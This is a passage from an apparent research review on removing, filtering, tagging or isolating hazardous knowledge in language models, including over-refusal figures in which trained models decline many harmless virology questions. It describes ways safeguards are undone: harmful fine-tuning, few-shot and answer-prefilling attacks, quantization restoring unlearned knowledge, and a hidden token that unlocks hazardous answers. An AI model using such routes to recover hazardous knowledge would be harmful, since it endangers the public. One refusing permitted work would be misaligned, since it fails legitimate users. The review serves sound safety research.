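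A multiple-choice test would have missed this, because a written answer can convey information even when it is wrong, unlike a wrong choice of letter. The figures probably overstate the danger, because a response counted if a single judge flagged it, and detailed instructions can still be useless. Lee, Han and Yun were also comparing unlearning with their own method, which marks hazardous text instead of erasing it.

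Other work from 2026 looks for better evidence of removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three results of unlearning: the model only stops producing the unwanted material, its internal traces of the material are weaker, or no trace is left. It places most gradient-based methods in the first category. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) also finds that a model can stop producing an output and still retain the knowledge, and calls for tests of the model's internal states. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) combines such tests with questions on neighbouring subjects, to check whether a method has removed the target or damaged everything around it. It also cites evidence that quantization, a routine way to shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, can restore supposedly unlearned knowledge. A developer could therefore find no sign of the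 knowledge when testing a model, then release a compressed version that has it. *K-Bench* (2026) criticises research on methods that alter the weights for assuming that a question-and-answer test is enough to show what knowledge remains.

Tests of whether knowledge has been removed have improved more than the methods for removing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists many newer techniques, including deleting parts of the network and training the model against simulated tampering. But outside testers have undone even methods designed to resist tampering, and the methods that resist it longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to the review, there may be fundamental limits to what anyone can remove after pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford call a capability extremely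 hard to remove once a base model has it.

The review suggests studying models that are ignorant because of filtering, such as those of O'Brien and colleagues, and using what is learned about how these models work internally to design better unlearning methods.

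## The case for teaching hazards together with norms

If nobody can reliably remove dangerous knowledge after pretraining, developers could keep it out from the start. Maini and colleagues accept the premise, which they put as "alignment is not unlearning", but they want models to learn norms during pretraining, from the same texts that introduce the harmful subject. They compare a model to an onion. Later training can peel away bad behaviour near the surface, but whatever the model absorbs early in pretraining stays in the core. Norms learned only in fine-tuning are also near the surface, so later training could peel them away too.

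In their view, a model whose training texts on cruelty or fraud all explain the harm has seen many examples of how to discuss these subjects responsibly and how to turn down a request, which a model trained only on safe text lacks.

### An earlier version of the argument

Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, credit this intuition to Jeff Wu's short blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), which is about how to train an anti-racist language model. Wu imagines a developer who removes every racist document from the training data. If a user then asks for an essay defending an openly racist thesis, the model may still write it, because its training data still contains plenty of essays and perhaps statements that resemble the thesis.

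Wu would instead leave the racist text in and use pretraining to give the model knowledge. Fine-tuning would then teach it how to behave, for example by rewarding it for arguing against the thesis. Wu concedes that this is harder than filtering, because the developer needs good examples, probably written with human help, and has to decide how the model should behave. But Wu thinks developers have to make that decision sooner or later, and that filtering only avoids it. In what Wu calls a "very imperfect analogy", parents who want to raise an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it rather than shelter them from it.

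Wu also predicted that filtering would work less well as models improved, because a better model could infer what a racist essay should contain without having read one. Wu expected fine-tuning to work better, because a better model would need fewer examples to learn the intended values. Neither prediction has held up in every case. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering out medicine became more effective as the models grew, though medicine depends far more than a racist essay does on facts that a model can't easily guess. On fine-tuning, Maini's team found that a little training on school mathematics was enough to weaken a conventionally trained model's refusals.

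Maini and colleagues therefore agree with Wu that the model should be taught rather than kept ignorant, but disagree about when and with what text. Wu would train the model on the racist documents as they are and correct its behaviour afterwards. Maini's team rewrites the documents first, so that the model's first exposure to the subject includes the objection to it.

### Turning harmful web pages into lessons

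Maini and colleagues begin by scoring each document in a large collection of educational web pages for safety, from 0 to 5. The worst element in a document determines its score. A document that scores 0 is suitable for all ages. Mild swearing or a passing mention of alcohol scores 1, and minor insults or amateur financial advice score 2. Stereotypes, moderate violence and brief mentions of weapons score 3. Slurs, extremist beliefs and detailed references to illegal activities score 4, and hate speech, threats and instructions for crimes score 5.

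Two classifiers score every document. One is a language model with 7 billion parameters that follows written instructions, and the other is a smaller model that the team trained on labelled examples. The team uses the higher score because it would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one. As a result, many pages that deserve a 0 get a higher score. Some of the models that the team rejected were much worse. One gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses, and its output listed self-harm and radiation exposure as the reasons.

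Suppose a pupil writes on a forum that a classmate is a smelly loser. This is a minor insult, so it scores 2. Documents that score from 1 to 3 go to Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model made by Meta, which rewrites each one using one of 12 prompts chosen at random. The post might become a podcast script, a textbook chapter, or a conversation in which a child repeats the insult and a parent explains why it hurts. The prompts require the model to keep the main ideas, explain why anything sensitive is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to quote on its own. This recontextualisation produced over 100 billion tokens of text.

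If the post also gave the classmate's home address and urged readers to send her abuse, it would score 5. The team turns documents that score 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a user's harmful request. Here the user might ask for help finding the classmate's address. The assistant acknowledges the request without condemning the user, declines, explains how publishing the address could endanger the classmate, and perhaps suggests talking to a teacher about the quarrel. The team also replaces the labels "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations, so that the refusals don't all have the same two speakers.

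Finally, Llama-3.1-8B turns the dialogue into what the team calls moral education, a short article like those on educational websites. The article drops the two speakers' exchange and focuses on the general principle, such as why people should respect one another's privacy online.

Early rewriting prompts that asked for a summary with context produced bland text that often left out important details. The team got better results by asking for a script that a teacher could read aloud and telling the model that "avoidance is not a solution to safe upbringing".

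### Results after harmless fine-tuning

Maini's team trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text to find out how much each kind helped. All the models then received the same chat training, which included examples of refusals, followed by training on school mathematics problems. This second step represented the ordinary, harmless adjustments a business might make to a model. The team then tested the models on four standard lists of harmful requests.

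| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages that scored 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education articles | 20.0% |

Adding tags to harmful text and using them to steer the model's answers lowered the rate to 8.4%. Safety pretraining also helped before any chat training. Given the beginnings of harmful texts, the conventional base model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained base model.

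The 43.8% figure matters most to people who hold this position, because the model that read only the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the model that read everything, as their argument would predict. This is some evidence against sheltering a model from everything unpleasant, but much weaker evidence against the filters other researchers have proposed for weapons knowledge. Keeping only pages that score 0 removes mild swearing, amateur legal advice and passing references to politics, along with many harmless pages the classifiers misjudged. O'Brien's filter removed documents on one specialist area of biology and kept insults and political content.

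A follow-up by several members of Maini's team, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, supports the finding about base models. It used the same kinds of lessons and the same model size, but varied when the lessons began. One model had them from the start, and two others had them after training on only safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining. A fourth trained on only safe text throughout and was the least safe of the base models under ordinary use.

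The models that began with a period of safe text often did best. Starting the lessons 20% or 60% of the way through training gave the safest base models and the best resistance to prompts that an automated search designed to break refusals. After mathematics training, starting at 0% or 20% worked better. Starting with safe text roughly matches the kind of upbringing that inspired Maini's team, although their original experiment mixed in the lessons from the beginning.

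Earlier lessons also made the models more willing to answer harmless requests. They made it easier for a simple classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the models' activations, as one would expect if the lessons taught the models to recognise harm.

### What the sequence of models can't show

The table's figures, about 10 percentage points for rewriting, 8.5 for refusals and 5 for moral education, measure what each ingredient added to the ones already in the mixture. Moral education might have achieved much more by itself, and the refusals might have achieved much less without the rewritten text. The team tested four of the eight possible combinations, counting the one with no ingredients, and none of the four included refusals or moral education without rewritten text.

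The moral education articles are reworked versions of the refusal dialogues, so it is hard to tell whether the last model improved because it learned ethical principles or because it read more material on the same harmful subjects. The team could have separated these explanations by comparing the articles with an equal amount of extra refusal dialogue.

In Maini and colleagues' figures, moral education lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, the smallest of the three reductions in both absolute and relative terms. The model that received it was the safest in the series, but it had also received all the other interventions. The figures therefore don't support their claim that "moral education brings the largest gain". Maini and colleagues also suggest that the model begins to internalise ethical principles.

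The lessons had little effect on general ability. The average score on nine standard tests was 42.8% for the model trained on unaltered pages, 42.7% for the one trained only on the safest pages, and 42.9% for the one given all three kinds of lesson. The first two scores are so close that they weaken the argument that filtering removes valuable knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the model trained only on the safest pages scored 34.6%, and the model given all the lessons scored 33.3%. The difference is small, but the rewritten text did not restore any lost facts on this test.

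### Deliberate attacks

Training on mathematics weakens refusals by accident. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime would train it on harmful requests paired with helpful answers, which is a much harder test of its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues ran this test on two of the chat models from Maini's study, a conventional one and one trained on filtered data. They fine-tuned each with five passes through 3,900 harmful examples, then measured compliance on 250 held-out requests. GPT-4o judged both whether the model tried to comply and whether it succeeded.

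The filtered model and its variants with added safeguards were only slightly and inconsistently more resistant to this training than their conventional counterparts. They were much more vulnerable to few-shot prompting, in which the attacker opens the prompt with examples of harmful requests and compliant answers for the model to imitate. Circuit breaking protected both models well. O'Brien's team warns that larger models may behave differently from these small ones.

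The retest shows that filtering offensive and harmful text did little to prevent a determined user from bringing back harmful behaviour, which is close to what Maini's team had said about filtering alone. But O'Brien's team describes the second model only as trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and doesn't mention rewritten pages, refusals or moral education. The retest is therefore little evidence about whether a model trained on that material would resist such a user any better, and Maini's own experiments with harmless fine-tuning can't settle that either.

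Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), a separate group, tested SafeLM, the model that Maini's team released after training it with the full method. *Beyond Safe Data* compares SafeLM with a conventional model and with one trained by the group's own method, which inserts short safety judgements throughout the pretraining text. All three models refused nearly every direct request, but the group's own model resisted two stronger kinds of attack better than SafeLM did. One was an automated search for prompts that break refusals. In the other, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "Sure, here is", and lets the model continue. The models also differed in their training data and chat training, so the difference may not be due to the method alone. Still, the results show that SafeLM's training leaves room for improvement even when the attacker can't change the model.

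### Hazardous knowledge or good manners

The larger doubt about the study is whether its models learned any hazardous knowledge. The scoring system mostly measures what is suitable for a general audience, and it covers insults, sex and extremism far more than laboratory methods. The refusal dialogues cover harassment, hacking, fraud, disinformation, privacy and similar harms. Some of these can involve technical skill, but biological and chemical weapons are not a separate category.

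The rewriting is also unlikely to preserve technical detail, because most of the prompts are for text suitable for pupils aged about 11 to 14. One of the paper's examples starts from a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings of three men in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about a postcard "from a long time ago" that showed people hanging from trees, and the parent explains racism gently and sensibly. But the printed excerpt omits the town, the year and the number of victims, and it adds the trees. A history lesson can still be useful after such changes, but a laboratory protocol would be useless without its exact quantities and temperatures.

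The most dangerous documents lose even more of their content. A page with instructions for a crime scores 5, so the model trains on a dialogue in which someone is refused help, and then an article about why the request was wrong, but never on a careful explanation of the instructions. For this material, Maini's team teaches the norm and withholds most of the knowledge, much as a filter would. This may be sensible training, but it doesn't test whether a model that has learned how to make a weapon can be trusted not to explain it.

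The tests could not have shown whether the models had dangerous technical knowledge. The models scored between 27% and 29% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Models this weak in chemistry or biology can give little dangerous technical detail, and the judge did not check whether the instructions in a harmful answer would work.

O'Brien and colleagues reconcile the two studies by suggesting that exposure to harmful text can improve how a model tends to behave, but that this benefit does not extend to what it knows. This is plausible, and if it is right, Maini's team has a strong case on harassment but a weak one on virology. It is still a hypothesis, because the two teams used different models, data and tests.

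Li, Tang and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. They built an artificial world in which invented relations link drugs to their effects. They wanted a model that would say what a drug does, including its side effects, but would not name a drug that causes a particular injury. They trained one model on data without any statements that led from an injury to a drug. For another, they kept those statements but reworded them to describe the injury as dangerous. Both models learned to refuse direct requests.

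When the attacker supplied the first words of the answer, the model with the reworded statements gave harmful answers 43.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% for the filtered model. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 62.0% and 43.2%. The filtered model could still give harmful answers because it had learned each drug's side effects and could infer the answers from them. When the researchers removed the side effects too, both rates fell almost to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73% to 54%.

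These results count against teaching hazards in the one setting where the hazard was a matter of fact, but the teaching was fairly crude. The models had only 135 million parameters, and the rewording followed a fixed template. Maini's team used 12 styles of explanation and added refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data, and their full method might do better in the same artificial world.

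## Keeping the knowledge but marking or isolating it

A third approach also lets the model learn about hazards, but makes its use of that knowledge depend on something the developer controls, rather than on norms the model learned in training. This can be a special token (a marker with no meaning in ordinary language) or a set of weights that the developer can delete. A company could then give a vetted virologist full answers and refuse everyone else, without training two models.

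### Tagging harmful text

The last part of Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining is a tag that stands for "potentially unsafe content". They inserted it at random points in passages that their classifiers had scored as unsafe, at about 50 tags per 1,000 tokens, and never put it in safe text. Rates of 30 and 100 per 1,000 worked less well. The model learns to predict the tag just as it learns to predict words, so the probability it gives to the tag at any point is a rough measure of how harmful the text has become.

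The developer uses this measure while the model is writing. Ordinary beam search develops several candidate answers side by side and keeps the most probable ones. Maini's team added a check, and called the result Safe Beam Search. At each step:

1. The program extends every candidate by one token, in several different ways.
2. For each extended candidate, it looks up the probability that the tag would come next.
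3. It discards the half of the candidates with the highest probabilities.
4. It keeps the most probable of the rest and repeats the process.

The rule is relative, so the program discards half the candidates and keeps the other half, even if all of them are harmless or all are harmful. It can steer the model away from a harmful answer only if a safer one is among the candidates.

With the tags and the search, the model's attack success rate after mathematics training was 8.4%, compared with 20.0% for the model that had only the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. When the team added tags to a conventionally pretrained model during fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%. Maini and colleagues conclude that the tags have to be added early. But the comparison probably exaggerates the importance of timing, because the model that scored 8.4% also seems to have been trained on the rewritten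 pages, refusals and moral education, which had nearly halved the rate without the tags.

Safe Beam Search is part of the software that runs the model, not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

### Answers that depend on a hidden token

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun train a model to give the dangerous answer to a question when a special token is present and to refuse the same question when the token is absent. Their method, Token Inoculation, adapts an earlier technique called inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for a bad behaviour during training so that the model associates the behaviour with being asked and doesn't show it otherwise.

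The method has four steps:

1. The team scores sentences for hazard. They took 1,000 sentences with laboratory terms such as "plasmid" and 1,000 with clinical terms such as "patient", and had a small language model convert each sentence into a list of numbers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that runs from clinical to laboratory text. A sentence's score is how closely its own numbers point in that direction.
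2. They put the special token before every sentence that scores above a threshold, which was 40.5% of the sentences in their biology documents. They then give a finished chat model a further round of pretraining on the marked text.
3. They fine-tune the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, each followed by the token and the correct answer. They also include 500 of the same questions followed by a refusal and no token, along with several thousand ordinary examples.
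4. When the model serves the public, the provider leaves the token out.

The scoring is crude. In one of the paper's examples, an article about the Epstein–Barr virus, the token precedes a sentence of ordinary immunology about the cells that control the infection. The tokens still matter, because fine-tuning without them lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score only to 36.9%.

With the marks, Qwen2.5-14B's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The model's general score, a weighted average over biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology, fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Plain refusal training, which used the same refusals but no hazardous answers, lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 1.9% but also lowered the general score to 47.9%. RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, lowered the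 WMDP-Bio score to 22.9% and the general score to 72.7%.

To compare such results, Lee, Han and Yun combine safety and usefulness in one number. Safety is the share of the original WMDP-Bio accuracy that has gone. Utility is the share of accuracy that remains on ordinary virology questions, where the original model scored 53.6% and the new one 48.2%:

safety = 1 − 17.9/79.2 = 0.774

utility = 48.2/53.6 = 0.899

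The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either number is low:

2 × 0.774 × 0.899 / (0.774 + 0.899) = 0.83

RMU scored 0.69. Plain refusal training averaged 0.42 over three runs, but the runs varied so much (standard deviation 0.35) that the average is a poor guide to what a developer would get.

The formula gives safety and utility equal weight, but a developer may weigh them differently. A model with a WMDP-Bio score of 1.9% has a safety score of 0.976. If it kept half of its virology knowledge, its combined score would be 0.66, well below Token Inoculation's 0.83. A developer who worries mainly about a pandemic might still choose that model.

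### Why the method needs closed weights

Placing the token at the start of the model's answer restored accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 80.4%, slightly above the original model's. A provider could use the token to give approved researchers access, but the knowledge remains intact in the model, and anyone who can insert the token can recover it.

Lee, Han and Yun therefore assume closed weights. The provider runs the model and decides which tokens reach it, and an attacker sees only the outputs. Typing the token into hazardous questions did not help users, and the model refused slightly more of these questions, 88.8% compared with 86.3%. When the provider also removed the token from the vocabulary used to convert users' text, the typed version split into five meaningless pieces, and refusals rose to 97.3%.

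Anyone with the weights could put the token at the start of the answer. Customers of a closed service could do the same if it let them write the first words of the model's reply and didn't block the token there. Lee, Han and Yun limit their claims to attackers who don't have the weights, and say that an open release would also need other defences.

### Refusals that reach legitimate users

Plain refusal training does so much damage because hazardous and harmless biology questions look alike. A question about how a virus enters a cell uses much the same words whether it comes from a test of weapons knowledge or a nursing exam, so a model that learns to refuse one tends to refuse the other. The model with plain refusal training refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, while the Token Inoculation model refused 33. Lee, Han and Yun attribute the difference to the model's knowledge of the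 answers it refuses. They tested this explanation by varying that knowledge.

Thirty-three is still a fifth of the questions, and the general score does not show all the damage. When the team trained and tested the model in chat format, it refused 20.4% of general biology questions, while the original refused none. Its accuracy on them fell from 89.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy outside science and technology did not fall, which helps keep the average up.

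When the models had to write their own answers, the unlearned ones could give away usable hazardous detail even in wrong answers. The refusing models gave away less, but turned down many more harmless questions:

| Model | Hazardous questions refused | Responses to hazardous questions with actionable detail | Virology questions refused | Virology questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
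| Original | 0.5% | 45.0% | 0% | 34.3% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 29.5% |
| Plain refusal training | 94.7% | 3.5% | 48.2% | 21.7% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 13.8% | 0% | 24.7% |

Plain refusal training leaked the least. Token Inoculation leaked about twice as much but left the model more useful to a virology student. The comparison with RMU is less fair because the team retrained the two refusing models for written answers but not the unlearned ones. Each figure comes from a single run.

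RMU is worse for legitimate users than its zero in the fourth column suggests. The RMU model never refused a student, but it got three-quarters of the virology questions wrong. The original model wasn't much better, so a larger model would make a fairer test. Even so, a student who gets a confident wrong answer may not know to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

Maini and colleagues are inconsistent about over-refusal. In their introduction they concede a modest loss of helpfulness, but in the section on their test of 300 harmless requests they report no loss and describe the safety-pretrained model as more helpful than the conventional one. Those requests touch on controversial subjects in general, so they wouldn't show whether the model refuses a biologist's harmless questions.

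### Reading risky text without learning to write it

Token Inoculation trains a model to produce hazardous text and then controls when it does so. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduces SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), a method that leaves out the training to produce hazardous text.

A classifier first labels the risky tokens in each document. The model reads all the tokens, but the loss depends on the label. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is:

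- −log *p* for an ordinary token, which rewards the model for predicting it;
- 0 for a risky token in the masked version, which neither rewards nor penalises the prediction;
- −log(1 − *p*) for a risky token in the unlikelihood version, which penalises the model for expecting it.

Suppose a forum post contains an insult, and the reply is "That was uncalled for." The model is not trained to predict the insult, but it is trained to predict the reply, which it does better if its activations represent the earlier words as hostile. Training therefore teaches the model to represent the insult without teaching it to write one.

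Wang's team tested this on OLMo 1B, an open model whose makers had filtered its training data for toxic text. In the last 4 billion tokens of training, they replaced some documents with 212 million tokens of Reddit posts that had failed that filter. Models trained with either version of SLUNG wrote less toxic text than one trained on the posts in the normal way. A simple classifier applied to their activations was also better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Training on only the harmless sentences from those posts did not improve recognition of toxic comments. The unlikelihood version made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, probably because it learned to avoid the site's style as well as the insults.

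In a second experiment, the team trained the model on facts about invented authors and labelled only the authors' names as risky. After normal training, 34.3% of the model's answers included a name. This fell to 4.1% with the masked version and 1.5% with the unlikelihood version. Both versions could still answer questions about the authors, usually by writing "she" or "he" in place of the name. The masked version got 20.8% of the questions fully right and the unlikelihood version got 22.3%, compared with 28.2% after normal training and 3.5% before training.

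The team meant this as a first test of an idea for copyrighted text, which a developer may want a model to know about but not reproduce, and the result is promising for that purpose. It is less reassuring for weapons, because a model that avoids a forbidden word but conveys everything else about it still reveals the secret, and a dangerous procedure is just as dangerous in other words.

The masked version is the same as the loss masking in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, but Rathi and Radford use it for the opposite purpose, to keep a model ignorant of medicine. The model still sees the masked words and may learn from them, which Wang's team considers a benefit and Rathi and Radford consider a risk. Rathi and Radford's results give some support to this worry. For their largest models, undoing loss masking by fine-tuning took only about a quarter as much text as undoing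 removal, which hides the words completely.

Masking taught one model about invented authors but kept another at chance on medical exams, most likely because the two teams left different text unmasked. Wang's team masked a name and trained the model on every fact around it. Rathi and Radford's classifier marks whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", so few of the remaining words depend on medical knowledge. A developer who masked only the names of pathogens would probably get a model that knew a good deal about them, and would have to mask the explanations too to keep it ignorant.

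### Routing a subject into removable weights

The methods so far spread hazardous knowledge through the whole network. Gradient routing controls where the model stores it. After each prediction, training sends an error signal back through the network and uses it to compute a gradient for every weight, a number that indicates which way to adjust that weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks parts of that signal depending on the kind of text, so that chosen text changes only a chosen region of the network. The developer can later delete that region.

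In one experiment, researchers added extra neurons to a small model and trained it on children's stories, routing stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands to those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and briefly retrained the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

Routing and filtering both require labels, but Cloud and colleagues argue that routing copes better with missing labels because of an effect they call absorption. In a larger model, they routed only the word "California" to a single entry in the activations. By the end of training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Once a region of the model specialises in a subject, related material that nobody labelled seems to end up there too. By contrast, when a filter misses a document, the whole model is trained on it.

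Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, simplified the procedure. They compute all the gradients normally and then apply a mask:

change in weight = −learning rate × mask × gradient

For text on the unwanted subject, the mask is 1 for the dedicated weights and 0 for all others. For clearly harmless text, the program switches the dedicated weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text the classifier is unsure about updates all the weights.

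The test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. At the same level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology after deletion than models trained on filtered articles, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Reaching the same general ability took about 6% more computation.

### One model for trusted users and another for everyone else

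Deleting a region gives the developer one restricted model. A company with several kinds of customer may want many, and training a separate filtered model for each would be far too expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAM ("gradient-routed auxiliary modules"), a method for getting many restricted models from a single training run. The work comes from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic.

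GRAM adds a small module to each layer of the network for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, it makes predictions with both the general weights and the virology module. This training always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time. The main experiment updated them half the time, because freezing them every time isolates the subject better but makes the model slightly weaker overall. Training on general text occasionally switches on a random module, so that the general weights work well with or without the modules.

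Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a model with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The model has a module for each of these four subjects, and each module can be on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. The paper gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that gets the virology module while other customers don't.

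Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject by finding how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted that subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means no loss, and 0.5 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did halfway through training. In a preliminary test on children's stories, switching off a topic gave a ratio of 0.77, almost the same as the 0.78 for models that had never seen the topic. Both ratios are high because most of a story about aliens is ordinary English. With the larger model and real scientific papers, deleting a module again worked about as well as filtering.

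GRAM did better than filtering when the team hid half of the labels. The filter treated unlabelled virology as general text, so the model learned it, and its ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.85. GRAM trained every module on the unlabelled text, and the ratio was 0.60 after the team deleted the modules. This is another example of absorption, which may be the best reason to prefer routing, since no company can label its training data perfectly. But the team hid labels at random, while a real classifier would tend to miss the same kinds of document every time, such as those in unusual formats or languages. Roland and colleagues list errors that aren't random as an open question.

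A simpler method did nearly as well as GRAM in most of the tests. A developer trains one model on filtered data and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. This matched GRAM when only one adapter was active, so a company that wants to filter its public model's training data and still serve virologists may need only an adapter. With all four adapters active, performance dropped on every subject, while GRAM's modules could be combined without this drop.

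Both methods improve on Token Inoculation by letting the developer delete the sensitive modules before releasing the weights, so someone who downloads the model has no key to look for. Keeping the modules on the company's own machines still carries some risk, because a thief who stole the complete model would get all of them.

The trend with size is also encouraging. From 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between the kept and removed subjects widened for GRAM, adapters and filtering alike. But the gap is a relative measure, and larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms than smaller ones. The results for the two largest sizes also come from only one run each.

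Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. The public and restricted versions of its current model have the same weights but different safeguards. With GRAM, the public version would lack the hazardous knowledge. However, the experiments did not include fine-tuning the model into a chatbot, a step every commercial model goes through, and nobody has yet shown whether that would strengthen or weaken the separation.

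Lee, Han and Yun try to separate dangerous virology from harmless virology sentence by sentence, whereas Roland's team put all kinds of virology papers in one module, so switching it off also removes vaccine research. A vetted laboratory with access to the module would be better off than under a filter, but a student without access would lose the whole subject. Finer modules might help if the knowledge can be divided that finely. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

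## Does a model need to know a hazard in order to refuse it?

A model trained without virology material will still get questions about it, and its developer would usually want it to decline the dangerous ones rather than guess. Whether it can do so depends on how much knowledge it needs to recognize the danger. A shop assistant can refuse to sell fireworks to a child without knowing how to make them. But if a customer asks which cleaning products to mix for extra strength, only an assistant who knows a little chemistry will recognize the danger.

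Supporters of teaching models about hazards think a model usually needs to know a hazard in order to refuse it. Maini's team found that a model trained on only the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than one trained on everything. But when Rathi and Radford removed medical words from a model's training data, the model became better at refusing medical questions.

### Recognising toxic text

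For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. For some models, they removed documents that scored as profane, insulting or threatening on Perspective, an automatic tool for rating online comments. They measured how often each model produced toxic text and how well it recognised toxic language after fine-tuning it for that task.

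The strictest filter removed 39% of a large collection of web pages. A model trained on the remaining pages produced 52% less toxic output than one trained on the whole collection, but its recognition scores were 5% lower on average. Nearly all of that loss came from two of the four tests, which used examples designed to fool classifiers. The score on the harder of these dropped from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on the two easier tests fell by no more than two points each. The filtered model could still recognise most plain abuse and had trouble mainly with the deceptive cases.

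Training on less text can't fully explain the decline in recognition. When the team instead removed the least toxic 8% of documents, recognition improved by 1.4% and toxic output rose by 16%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a change of a percent or two means little, but recognition did get steadily worse as the filter got stricter. Fine-tuning on labelled examples of toxic language did not close the gap. Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritize recognition during pretraining and use later methods to reduce toxic output.

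### Adding text from 4chan

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether those later methods work better on a model trained on more toxic text. They assume that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, so toxic text pushes the activations one way and harmless text another. A model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the one for slang, for example, pushing the model away from toxicity also makes it worse at slang.

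They call this overlap entanglement. For a concept *i* with direction **v**ᵢ, scaled to length 1, it is the largest overlap with any other concept:

entanglement of *i* = the maximum of |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

A value of 0 means the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it lies along the same line as another. The formula ignores sign because two opposite directions can't be changed separately either.

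To see how entanglement depends on the training data, the team built a tiny model that had to represent 12 kinds of sequence in only four dimensions. In a space that small, the average entanglement can't fall below 0.43, and in the trained models it was around 0.8. Sequences that were rare in the training data had higher entanglement than that, but it dropped sharply as the team added more examples of them. Toxic text is rare in a filtered collection, so a model trained on one may represent toxicity in a similarly entangled way.

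In the main experiment, the team trained versions of OLMo 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same 20 billion or so tokens of filtered web text. To this they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, which made up from 0% to 25% of the total, depending on the version, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice.

Next they fitted a probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads (small units within its layers) to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. When 25% of the training text came from 4chan, the probes' average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than with none (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). Li, Chen and colleagues emphasize the heads with the most accurate probes, because the model trained with 4chan text had more of them. This is indirect support for their theory, since they measured entanglement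 itself only in the tiny model.

The team used the best heads to reduce toxic output. Their method, activation steering, shifts the activations of 30 selected heads away from toxicity as the model writes. The table shows toxicity on two sets of prompts, scored from 0 to 100. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as steering damages the model's general ability.

| 4chan text | Steering | Toxicity, Toxigen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
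|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Before steering, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model. After steering, it was less toxic at every strength. Comparing the two at equal strengths somewhat overstates its advantage, because strong steering also damaged it more, raising its loss to 3.23. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. On the Toxigen prompts, the weakly steered 4chan model was both less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and better at predicting ordinary text. On the other prompts, it was about as toxic as the clean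 model under medium steering, again with a lower loss.

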